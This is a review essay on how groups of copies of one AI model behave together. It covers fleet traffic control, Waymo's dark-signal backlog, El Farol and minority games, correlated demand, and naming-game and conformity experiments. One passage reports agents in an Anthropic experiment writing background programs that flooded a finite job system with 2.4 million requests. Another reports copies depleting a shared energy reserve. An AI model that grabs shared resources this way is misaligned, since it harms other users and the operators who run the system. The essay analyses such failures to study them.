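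One analysis partly avoids this problem by including only vehicles moving slower than 23 metres per second (about 51 mph). The researchers measured how widely those vehicles' speeds and accelerations varied on Friday between 7 and 8 a.m. The determinant of the covariance matrix was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. Its square root is proportional to the area the data cover, so that area was about 16% smaller for the closer vehicles. This is better evidence than the fuel figures, but it comes from a single hour and could still reflect differences between lanes or stretches of road. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Their figure of about 9% better fuel economy comes from simulation, with controlled cars making up 4% of the traffic.

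*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) presents evidence that the single car with the hand-designed controller dissipated a stop-and-go wave during the same week. An older hand-designed controller, FollowerStopper, had a similar effect on a circular track with 21 drivers, where one controlled car reduced the variance of speeds by 50% to 80%. If one suitable car can damp a wave, any benefit on Interstate 24 may have come from individual cars acting separately, without cooperation between copies.

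A cleaner test would switch the whole fleet between the learned controller and ordinary ACC at random times within each morning. The weather, the road and the number of fleet cars would then be much the same in both conditions.

### Speed-limit signs that learned as a group

The same interstate also has a system whose agents did train together. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one shared policy for electronic speed-limit signs. They trained eight signs together in simulation, tested 34 in a larger simulation, and deployed the policy on 67 on March 8, 2024. The signs were about half a mile apart in both training and deployment, so the larger system covered more road while each sign's surroundings stayed similar.

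Each sign receives speed and traffic data from its own location and the next sign upstream, and the speed limit selected by the next sign downstream. The signs select their limits in order, starting with the one furthest downstream. They can therefore share a policy without predicting each other's choices, which was the difficulty for two robots in a corridor.

A chain like this could also pass a mistake from sign to sign. A fixed rule stops each sign from showing a limit more than 10 mph above its downstream neighbour's. If one sign wrongly showed 30 mph, the rule would hold the next three signs upstream to 40, 50 and 60 mph. Under this rule alone, the fourth could show 70 mph again.

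In the first seven weeks, the signs made almost nine million decisions. At the 57 signs with an ordinary 70 mph maximum, the learned policy's choice stood about 98% of the time, and hand-written safety rules changed the rest. The figure fell to 87% in the eastbound afternoon peak, so the policy needed the most correction in heavy traffic. These percentages measure how often the policy complied with the operator's rules. The researchers left the question of whether the signs reduced crashes or delays for later analysis.

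### When every car depends on the same server

The most serious fleet-wide problems in the Nashville test came from the Speed Planner's server, not from cars following each other. On Wednesday, the server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday, it responded slowly or not at all because the computation for each response had grown enormously. More than 80 cars lost the same input at the same time, however far apart they were. By Friday, the team had changed the server to run the computation periodically and send stored results, which made responses more than 100 times faster. The measurements of traffic behind the controlled cars include Thursday, so they partly describe a fleet without its planner.

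The cars kept driving during these failures because each could still follow the vehicle ahead using its own ACC. In simulation on the recording described above, Lichtlé and colleagues' earlier controller achieved a gain of 17% without the planner, compared with 20% with it. The deployed controller may have lost more of its benefit, because it doesn't receive the distance to the car ahead.

Another fault was in the software itself. The controller was supposed to work only westbound, and an early version determined direction by checking whether the car's GPS latitude was increasing. In standstill traffic the reading sometimes drifted the other way, so the software could misclassify a westbound car as eastbound. Every copy had this fault, and a traffic jam could trigger it in many of them at once, when the controller was most needed. The team replaced the check with one that compared ten recent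 positions with a map of the road.

Robotaxis can hold up traffic when they wait for a shared service instead of carrying on without it. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at or near intersections and added to the congestion. The company suspended its ride service that evening and resumed it the next day.

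A few days later, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation within a short period that the requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. The software could therefore handle most dark signals. The failure was in the confirmation check, which Waymo had introduced when its fleet was much smaller.

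The number of cars and their shared software both contributed, but in a different way from a line of cars with cruise control. A single Waymo car at a dark signal would have made the same request and quickly received an answer. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. About ten then need help at any moment, and rarely more than 20. If a power cut prompts 300 of them to ask at once, a staff large enough for 20 requests falls far behind. Spacing the cars further apart would weaken a stop-and-go wave but would not shorten this queue of requests. Physical interaction came afterwards, when the waiting cars blocked other traffic.

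Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross intersections with dark signals more decisively. The cars send fewer requests to remote staff, which lets the service support a larger fleet. The update also removes some of the human checks on those crossings. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark intersection, every car in the fleet is more likely to make that mistake without a human check.

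## Copies competing for a limited resource

A power cut prompted many Waymo cars to ask for help at once, which overloaded the company's remote staff. Copies of one policy can also overload a shared service on an ordinary day if they all apply the same reasoning to decide when to use it.

### The El Farol and minority games

The standard model of this problem, introduced by the economist W. Brian Arthur in 1994, is named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Each week, N people decide separately whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable only if at most C of them go. For software agents, C is the capacity of a resource such as a server, and an overload is a round in which more than C agents request it. The agents usually know the attendance in recent rounds, but not what the others will do next.

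If all agents run the same deterministic rule on the same attendance record, they make the same choice, so attendance is either 0 or N. Everyone goes when the rule predicts a quiet evening and nobody goes when it predicts a crowd, so either prediction turns out wrong. A better forecasting model can't fix this, because every copy would use it. Filling the bar exactly to capacity requires some form of symmetry breaking, such as random choices.

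The simplest random rule for N agents sharing C places is for each agent to go with probability C/N, which makes the average attendance C. With four agents and two places, each agent goes with probability 1/2, and three or four turn up 31% of the time. A lower probability reduces overloads but leaves more places empty.

In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the El Farol bar problem into the minority game. An odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. If most agents follow the same rule, they end up in the majority and lose. According to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), agents with identical prediction strategies either fall into repeating cycles or fail to use the available capacity efficiently.

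### How correlated choices add up

Let $X_i$ be 1 if agent i requests the resource and 0 if it doesn't. If each agent requests with probability p, then $X_i$ has variance p(1−p). If any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρp(1−p). The variance of total demand A is the sum of the N variances and the N(N−1) covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=Np(1-p)+N(N-1)\rho p(1-p)=Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

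*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses this formula to argue that agents with similar reasoning cause more overloads. The table shows the standard deviation of demand for p = 1/2, with its ratio to average demand in brackets.

| Correlation ρ | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 (10%) | 50 (1%) |
| 0.1 | 16.5 (33%) | 1,582 (32%) |
| 1 (identical choices) | 50 (100%) | 5,000 (100%) |

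When agents are independent, relative fluctuations shrink as the group grows. With any positive correlation, they level off:

$$\frac{\sigma_A}{Np}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}\left(\frac1N+\frac{N-1}{N}\rho\right)}\;\longrightarrow\;\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}\,\rho}$$

If 10,000 agents each independently send a request with probability 0.5, a service needs capacity for 5,100 requests to cover demand two standard deviations above average. If the agents' requests instead have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the service needs capacity for about 8,160.

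A small test can easily miss the effect of correlation between agents. With 8 agents, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation by only about 30%, from 1.4 to 1.8. With 1,000 agents, the same correlation makes it ten times as large as for independent agents.

Copies also share the same average demand, which the formula takes as given. If 100 agents compete for 50 places and each independently requests one with probability 0.6, they overload the resource 97% of the time. The overload occurs because every copy has the same excessive request probability, even though their choices are uncorrelated.

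Correlations can be well above 0.1 even between different models. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. Averaging the remainder over any number of such models would still leave at least about half the variance of a single model, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5. Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, though seven models is a small sample.

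Such agreement can also help. In the same researchers' simulated market, replacing random traders with copies of a language model brought the price closer to the true value. But when every trader received the same commentary, which falsely described the asset as overvalued, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on a lower estimate, so some agents may just have been following instructions. Agreement helps when the same action is right for every agent, which is never true when a resource can serve only some of them.

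### Language models in the El Farol game

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments in which three or four agents competed for one or two places over 30 to 100 rounds. They told the agents how many agents and places there were, and the attendance for the last five to ten rounds. Some groups used larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and others used smaller models from the same companies.

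With four agents and two places, the larger models caused an overload in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31% for coin tosses. The more capable models did worse, but capability may not be the cause, because the runs also differed in the personalities the researchers assigned and in how they added randomness. The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, which puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent experiments with large models in a category whose members took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to request a place, so a 72.5% overload rate would mean that the average agent took part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds.

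The researchers suggest that similar reasoning synchronised the agents, but their experiments with uniform personalities point to excessive average demand. Three agents with the same one-sentence personality in their prompts competed for one place. Cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. The paper's diversity measure implies typical correlations of at most about 0.15 in these groups. Three independent agents that each requested the place 80% of the time would overload it in 90% of rounds, so the shared sentence could produce the optimists' result just by making each agent request the place too often.

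In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used seven agents and much smaller models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. The models only predict the next number in the attendance record. Separate code turns this forecast into a probability that demand will stay within capacity, and a number called the agent's disposition determines how far it follows or opposes the forecast. Johnson compared five set-ups with one to six places:

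| Set-up | Learning | Overload with fewer than four places |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws with probability C/N | No | Lowest |
| Identical models | Yes | Highest |
| Different models | No | In between |
| Different models | Yes | High |
| Different models that form "tribes" | Yes | High, but lower than without tribes |

Learning changes only an agent's disposition, not the model's weights. The surrounding code also groups agents with similar dispositions into tribes. The seven agents usually split into tribes of three, three and one. If the members of each tribe act together, the variance of demand is proportional to $3^2+3^2+1^2=19$, compared with $7^2=49$ if all seven agents act together. With two places, tribes reduced the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points.

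With four or more places, the two most elaborate set-ups had the fewest overloads. The ranking reversed when capacity was about half the number of agents, and the same reversal appeared in groups of 11 and 15. Johnson concludes that sophistication helps only when the resource is abundant, and recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars sharing two charging stations.

The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. The first set-up has no working language model, and its agents draw with a probability based on C/N, which the other agents never receive. In the tribal set-up, average demand stayed at three or four requests even when there was room for more. Seven agents tossing fair coins would produce the same reversal. With three places, they would overload the resource 50% of the time, compared with 35% for agents drawing with probability C/N. With four places, the figures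 are 23% and 36%. The reversal may therefore have occurred only because about half the agents made requests whatever the capacity. Identical software would work for the seven cars if each copy made its own random draws with the right probability.

Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the group failed. When the resource had one place, followers in the tribal set-up won 84% of rounds, even though 91.5% of rounds were overloads. Agents also scored a point for staying away during an overload, so most of these wins went to agents that didn't use the resource.

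### Eleven players, two models

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, kept the group at eleven agents and varied how many ran the same model, which separates the effect of sharing a model from the effect of group size. The agents played the minority game, gaining a point for a win and losing one for a loss. Some ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent received the last three winning sides and its own recent results.

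A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points per round more than the Flash-Lite agents around it. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six, they scored 0.33 points less than the others. Eleven Pro agents lost 0.40 points each per round, while eleven Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26, about as much as agents choosing by coin toss would lose.

The researchers explain this with a simple model. Each Flash-Lite agent chooses the crowd's preferred side with probability 1/2 + ε, and each Pro agent chooses the opposite side with probability q. The two pulls balance when the share of Pro agents is

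$$f^*=\frac{2\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon+2q-1}$$

The Pro agents are usually in the minority and win until they exceed this share, when they turn their own side into the majority. The estimates ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737 give a share of 0.14, or between one and two agents out of eleven, which is close to the 0.13 at which the measured advantage vanished. The match is partly luck, because the uncertainty in the estimates allows any share from 0.07 to 0.25.

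Pro agents' choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 in mixed groups and 0.16 when all eleven agents ran Pro. For the all-Pro group, the formula above gives a variance 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 times that of independent agents, and the measured ratio was 2.59. The eleven Flash-Lite agents also shared weights, but their choices had zero correlation. Shared weights therefore produce correlated choices only if the model has a consistent rule, and Pro, the more capable model, had one. The evidence is thin because each setting had only one to three runs.

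Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told models that the other players were copies of themselves, then had them play a single round without communication. In two-player games that reward players for choosing differently, several small open-weight models scored close to the worst possible, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well. Cost kept the researchers from testing those two in larger groups. In games where four to six agents each had two options and shared resources lost value as more agents used them, eight of the eleven open-weight models did worse than the game's standard equilibrium. Telling models about the copies may not matter much, since in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that information changed what they wrote in their reasoning but had little effect on the results.

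All these groups are far smaller than the fleets of agents that companies could run. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) used 20 agents that could talk to each other, and Mori and Johnson say attendance settled slightly above capacity. If the correlation among Pro agents stayed at 0.16 in a group of 101, the variance would be 17 times that of independent agents, but nobody has measured whether the correlation stays the same at that size.

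### A flooded job queue

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with finite bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117.

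A single program working at that rate would need about 22 hours to send that many requests, so a modest number of agents could do it in an afternoon. Anthropic doesn't say how many agents there were or how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it isn't clear how much capacity the requests wasted.

Anthropic presents the flood as an example of agents making similar decisions. Incentives could also explain it, because an agent that asks more often than its competitors may get more jobs accepted, whichever model it runs. Repeating the experiment with a mixture of models would help separate the two causes.

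Copies of a model can also overuse a resource that they will need in later rounds. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one model a shared energy reserve that refilled over time. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, and told each agent only to keep its own electricity supply going. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was at or below the maximum renewal, and depleted it when demand was higher. In the scarcest condition, early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum renewal. The researchers calculated that even self-interested agents could have sustained the reserve if they had given enough weight to their own future supply. Every group consisted of one model, so the results don't show whether a mixed group would have done better.

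### Random delays

The usual remedy for colliding requests is random back-off, in which each agent waits a random time before trying again. Anthropic says its coding tool, Claude Code, uses a related method, shifting the start of each scheduled task so that many sessions don't contact its servers at the same moment.

In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe 11 Claude Code agents that shared one account. Three failed with connection errors, although the service could have handled all 11 in sequence. The researchers believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures. They then built a program that sits between the agents and the service, limits simultaneous requests and retries failed ones.

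In tests with simulated agents and a simulated service, this reduced failures from 100% to 10% with 10 agents and from 100% to zero with 50. Retrying mattered most. In a simulation of the original incident, 64% of agents failed without it, and 82% failed when the program only limited simultaneous requests. The simulated agents were simple scripts that gave up after an unrecoverable error. The researchers argue that agents retrying separately would collide again, but they didn't test this.

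Their retry formula shows how that could happen. The wait before attempt k is

$$d_k=\min\bigl(d_{\max},\;d_{\mathrm{base}}\cdot2^k+U\bigr)$$

where U is a random time between zero and $d_{\mathrm{base}}$. The fixed part doubles with each attempt, but the random part doesn't grow. Agents that fail together therefore try again within $d_{\mathrm{base}}$ of each other, whether there are 10 or 1,000 of them, and once they reach the maximum wait, they all wait equally long. HiveMind's central queue can spread these requests out. Without such a queue, a larger group needs a wider range of random waits, just as agents at a doorway need a lower chance of going when there are more of them.

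Asking a language model to randomise is less reliable than doing it in code. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number that it could use or ignore. The correlation between Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but hardly changed in groups with three. The random numbers didn't restore the Pro agents' advantage, and in groups with only one Pro agent, that agent lost the advantage it had. Only 58% of Pro agents' choices matched the obvious rule of choosing the first side when the number was below one half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

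Mori and Johnson instead used code to reverse 15% of the agents' final choices in some runs. If the reversals are independent, this multiplies the covariance between two agents by $0.7^2=0.49$. It also moves every agent's p towards one half, which is harmful if the right value is 1/100.

### Quotas and prices

A quota limits how much each agent can take, regardless of how it reasons. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested this in groups of four with one dominant agent. When that agent could take everything left in a shared pool, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B emptied it within two to four rounds. With a per-round limit, the pool lasted all 12 rounds with GPT-5 and more than three times as long with Llama as it had without the limit.

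*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the shared system has to enforce usage limits, because agents that hold back voluntarily lose out to those that don't. The operator also has to lower each agent's quota as the group grows. A quota of 10 jobs an hour per agent suits 8 copies on a system that can handle 80 jobs an hour, but it would let 80 copies submit 800.

Prices work by giving agents with less urgent jobs a reason to wait. They are less useful when all copies have equally urgent jobs and the same budget, since a slight error in the price then attracts either all of them or none. An auction with random tie-breaking would avoid this. None of the experiments described here tested prices for access with language-model agents.

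### Agreed protocols

Agents that can agree on a rota can do better than agents that choose independently at random. If exactly C of the N agents go each round and all take equal turns, demand always equals capacity, so its variance is zero. The variance formula gives the same result when ρ is set to the average correlation across all pairs, which is −1/(N−1). Each copy needs a different place in the rota, and the schedule has to change whenever a copy joins.

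Looser agreements have had mixed results. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested one with 12 fishing companies, all run by Claude 3 Haiku. Each company told the others its decision and how that decision would change under different conditions, for example that it would keep its fleet small if they did too. Compared with sharing only decisions and reasons, this raised a sustainability score by 25.2% and kept the fishery above a critical level for two more seasons. The fish stock still collapsed within the eight-season test.

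*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents propose and vote on their own fishing rules, which the software enforced. When fish were abundant, this raised the share of groups in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. It did not help under the worst scarcity, when no division of the catch could have kept all five alive.

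## Language models agreeing on a word: how group size changes the outcome

Copies that compete for a limited resource do badly when they all make the same choice, but in other tasks that is the goal. For example, agents working on one codebase need a common name for each function, though it may hardly matter which name they pick. In experiments of this kind, copies of one language model usually agree, but what they agree on can depend on the number of copies.

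In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how group size changes the outcome when language models try to agree on a word. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, and each group consisted of copies of a single model. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to a summary by Shamim Quadir of City St George's, University of London.

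### The naming game

The agents played the naming game, a standard model of how a convention can form without anyone in charge. At each step, two agents drawn at random from the group each chose one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each then learned what the other had chosen.

An agent remembers only its own word, its partner's word and the points from each of its last five interactions. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a group, so the agents' only reason to aim for a common word is to match their current partner. A group counts as reaching consensus once at least 98% of its latest 3N interactions are matches.

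Running this with live models is expensive. In a group of 10,000, one round of N interactions takes 20,000 responses, and a run can last 1,000 rounds. Flint and colleagues avoided the cost by using the short memory. Each remembered interaction has four possible combinations of words, so the number of different memories an agent can have is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{5}4^h=\frac{4^6-1}{3}=1{,}365$$

For each model and word pair, the researchers presented every possible memory to the model and recorded the probability it gave to each word. The resulting table is the model's complete policy for the game. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word using the stored probabilities.

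In a 2025 preprint, Flint and colleagues compared stored probabilities with 1,000 live responses for each of 64 memories. The responses differed significantly from the stored probabilities at the 5% level for four memories, when about three would be expected by chance. Groups of live agents closely matched the simulated groups for three combinations of model and word pair. Nobody can run the same check on a million live agents, but the stored probabilities should be just as accurate there, because an agent's memory has the same form in a group of any size.

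### When the group departs from its members

The researchers define an agent's individual preference as its choice when its memory is empty. The group's preference is the share of runs that settle on each word. With 24 agents, the two differed in three ways, and both Llama and GPT showed all of them:

| Word pair | Individual agents | Groups of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Favoured "Mexican" | Favoured "Mexican" more strongly |
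| White, African | Neutral | Favoured "African" |
| straight, gay | Favoured "straight" | Favoured "gay" |

The first result is unsurprising, since a word that starts slightly ahead produces more matches and so its lead grows. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) had already reported the second result, that a group can develop a preference even when its individual agents are neutral.

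The second and third results make sense given the whole table. An individual preference is one entry out of 1,365, and an agent uses that entry only for its first choice. Suppose a model opens with either word equally often, but after a mismatch it repeats "African" 70% of the time and "White" 50% of the time. A single agent would look neutral, but mismatches would make "African" more common in the group. The standard mathematical version of the game supports this explanation, because its agents have a fixed bias that doesn't depend on memory, and only the first result occurs.

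The direction also depends on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his".

### From near toss-up to certainty

When GPT agents chose between the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" was 59.9% with 3 agents (62.6% in the preprint), 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. A designer who ran three copies 20 times would typically see a split of about 12 to 8. A fair coin flipped 20 times lands heads at least 12 times in about a quarter of trials, so the designer could easily conclude that the copies had no preference, even though groups of 1,000 settled on "African" in every run.

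Adding agents made the outcome more predictable for every model and word pair that could reach consensus, but the group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Llama consistently chose the same word from "short" and "tall" with two agents, while Qwen's choice between "Black" and "White" remained somewhat uncertain up to about 10,000 agents.

Tests on small groups can also predict the wrong word for larger ones. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. Someone who tested one, two and then five copies would get "straight" each time and could reasonably expect the same from fifty, but fifty copies would choose "gay". Extrapolating the trend would help only if the tests were precise enough to show the preference weakening as the group grew.

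### Why chance matters less in a large group

Flint and colleagues explain these results with an equation for an infinitely large group, a mean-field approximation like those used for robot teams. Let $x_k$ be the fraction of agents whose memory is in state k, one of the 1,365 possibilities. Then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=\sum_{i,j}P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j\;-\;x_k$$

The last term covers agents leaving state k, since each new interaction changes an agent's memory. The sum covers agents entering it. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability $x_ix_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that this meeting leaves the first agent in state k. That probability comes straight from the stored table. (An agent whose memory is already full of one word can also re-enter the same state, which the sum includes.)

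The equation has no randomness and all agents start with empty memories, so an infinite group always follows the same path. It usually ends in one of two states, with every memory full of one word or full of the other. Such a state is stable if a few dissenters would die out rather than spread.

The preprint reports the stability of each state, which explains several of the results. In large Llama groups, agreement on "gay" is stable, but agreement on "straight" is not. With "less" and "more", agreement on either word is not stable, and large Llama groups stay divided. For GPT with "White" and "African", agreement on either word is stable, so the result depends on which side of a boundary the group starts on. Groups with empty memories start on the side that leads to "African".

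A real group deviates from this path because its members' choices are random, and the deviations shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Suppose a group of any size settles on word A unless fewer than 45% of its agents start with A, and each agent has a 50% chance of starting with A. By chance, the share starting with A falls below 45% in 38% of runs with 10 agents, 14% with 100 and fewer than 0.1% with 1,000.

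This also helps explain Llama's reversal. A small group can agree within a few rounds, before its members have used much of the table beyond the first entry, so its outcome mostly reflects individual preferences. In a larger group, early luck rarely decides the outcome, and agents' responses to matches and mismatches have time to become the main influence.

### The largest group that can agree

Larger groups became more decisive in the naming game, but in other experiments they became less able to agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026), in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, also gave copies of one model two options, but their agents had no memory and no reward. At each step, one agent received a list of every other agent's current opinion and chose its own opinion again. The options had meaningless names, such as "k" and "z", which the researchers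 swapped at random to cancel any preference for a letter.

Let m be the majority's lead, the difference between the two camps as a fraction of the group. With a 60–40 split, m is 0.2. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right]$$

where m is positive if the first option leads. The same formula describes how atoms line up in a magnet. The number β is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. When β is 0, the agent ignores the others and chooses at random. When it is 1, an agent facing a 60–40 split joins the majority about 60% of the time, which only reproduces the split. When it is 3, the agent joins the majority 77% of the time, so the lead grows.

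A growing lead isn't enough for full agreement, because a single dissenter prevents it. Even when all the others agree, an agent still picks the other option with probability $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$, or approximately $e^{-2\beta}$. Over one round, a group of N then produces about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters. Keeping that number below one requires

$$\beta>\tfrac12\ln N$$

which is the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive from the theory of magnets. With β = 2, about one choice in 56 goes against a unanimous group. That is roughly one dissenter every two rounds in a group of 30, but 18 per round in a group of 1,000. Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, just as larger robot teams need more reliable robots if every one has to arrive.

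For most models, the majority force also fell as the group grew. The largest group that can agree is the one at which the falling force meets the rising threshold:

| Model | Largest group that can agree | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 | not reached |

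Groups above the limit can still agree in principle, but the time they need grows exponentially with group size and soon becomes too long to be useful. Below the limit, it grows only logarithmically. In one run, 150 Llama agents failed to agree within ten rounds, so the researchers split them into two groups by opinion. They kept splitting the groups until each one could agree, which left much smaller groups, including one of 25 agents.

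More capable models generally had higher limits. De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose, because the agents only had to read a list, not maintain relationships.

The two studies' results for GPT-4o seem to conflict. Its agents become perfectly consistent in naming games with 1,000 agents, but in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment they can't agree in groups much larger than 80. The difference probably lies in what each agent receives. A naming-game agent has at most five interactions in memory, however large the group. In the other experiment, each agent receives a list with 29 entries in a group of 30 and 999 in a group of 1,000, so adding agents also lengthens the policy's input. De Marzo and colleagues found that the models' ability to count items changed little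 with longer lists, which suggests that miscounting isn't the main problem. Their agents also had to choose afresh each time without seeing their own previous opinion, whereas a naming-game agent with five matches in memory has good reason to repeat its choice.

### Groups stuck on the opinion they like less

In these experiments, De Marzo and colleagues chose options that no model strongly preferred. A second paper, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), uses 100 pairs of real opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". It tests nine models, again with one model per group, and adds a bias h to the formula:

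$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\right\}$$

A bias of 0.2 towards an opinion has the same effect on an agent as a 20-point lead for that opinion. The majority and the bias can pull in opposite directions, and if the majority is strong enough, the group can stay on the side its members like less. In the theory, this is possible when β is above 1 and

$$|h|<\sqrt{1-\frac1\beta}-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac1\beta}$$

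The limit is about 0.27 for β = 2 and about 0.43 for β = 3. Models that follow the majority more closely can therefore get stuck on a word despite a stronger preference for another.

Most of the simulations used groups of 50. Copies of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently settled on gender self-identification. When 70% started with the other opinion, some groups settled on each. When 90% did, nearly every group stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model settled on renewable energy from every starting split, because its bias was strong enough to overcome an opposing majority.

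More than 60% of opinion pairs fell within the range where Gemma could get stuck, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers checked the formula on 20 opinion pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of agents on the less-preferred side. The formula correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed on that side from those for which they recovered.

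Agents that never change their opinion can create an artificial majority. In one test, adding 35 of them made 50 Gemma agents switch to the other opinion, which the 50 kept after the researchers removed the 35. For some opinion pairs, a minority of less than 10% that never changed its opinion was enough.

In both this paper and the naming-game study, "misalignment" means a gap between what a group chooses and what its members or the same group would otherwise prefer, not a conflict with human values. The conformity experiments needed a lopsided start or stubborn agents to produce this gap. The naming-game groups started with empty memories and no outside pressure, so their reversals are stronger evidence that interaction alone can overturn a preference.

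De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents, using three models and three opinion pairs. As groups grew, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the bias tended to shrink. The researchers conclude that larger groups are at least as likely to get stuck as smaller ones. In the earlier study, by contrast, the majority force of most models fell as groups grew. The newer models may handle long lists better, but it's hard to tell because the two studies share no models.

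The size check measured how individual agents respond to lists of different lengths, not how long whole groups of 500 stay stuck. Theory suggests that larger groups would stay stuck longer even with the same β and h, because escaping by luck requires many agents to deviate at about the same time. In the magnet model, the average time to escape grows exponentially with group size. A small test group could therefore recover from a bad start that would trap a large one.

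### What the games leave out

All three studies offer two options and require an answer. Real agents can often propose something else, keep both names or reject a partner's suggestion. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) relaxes both restrictions by letting agents choose from a practically unlimited pool of words and letting the listener accept or reject each one. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) offers ten options, but always to 16 agents, so it can't show the effect of size. Flint and colleagues also tried having agents exchange short reasons for their choices. Group preferences still emerged from neutral agents and grew stronger in larger groups, but the researchers have not yet tested whether reversals occur.

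The choices also have no consequences outside the game. An agent choosing a file format could run the program and discover that the majority is wrong, but no such check exists for "k" and "z". De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can already cooperate on complex tasks.

Another objection is that models may recognise the naming game from their training data and reproduce its known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to learn how groups of models behave in an established experiment, and points to the group preferences that arose among neutral agents. The size effects are a better answer, because a model could have learned from its training data that groups tend to agree, but that wouldn't lead it to change its word when a sixth agent joins, especially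 since the prompt doesn't mention a group.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The naming-game study and the study of majority force both used models from 2024 or earlier, apart from QwQ-32B. The conformity study included GPT-5 mini, but with minimal reasoning. In the naming game, models had to give their word before their reason, which made the stored table possible. An agent that reasons at length before choosing might notice that it is in a coordination game and respond differently.

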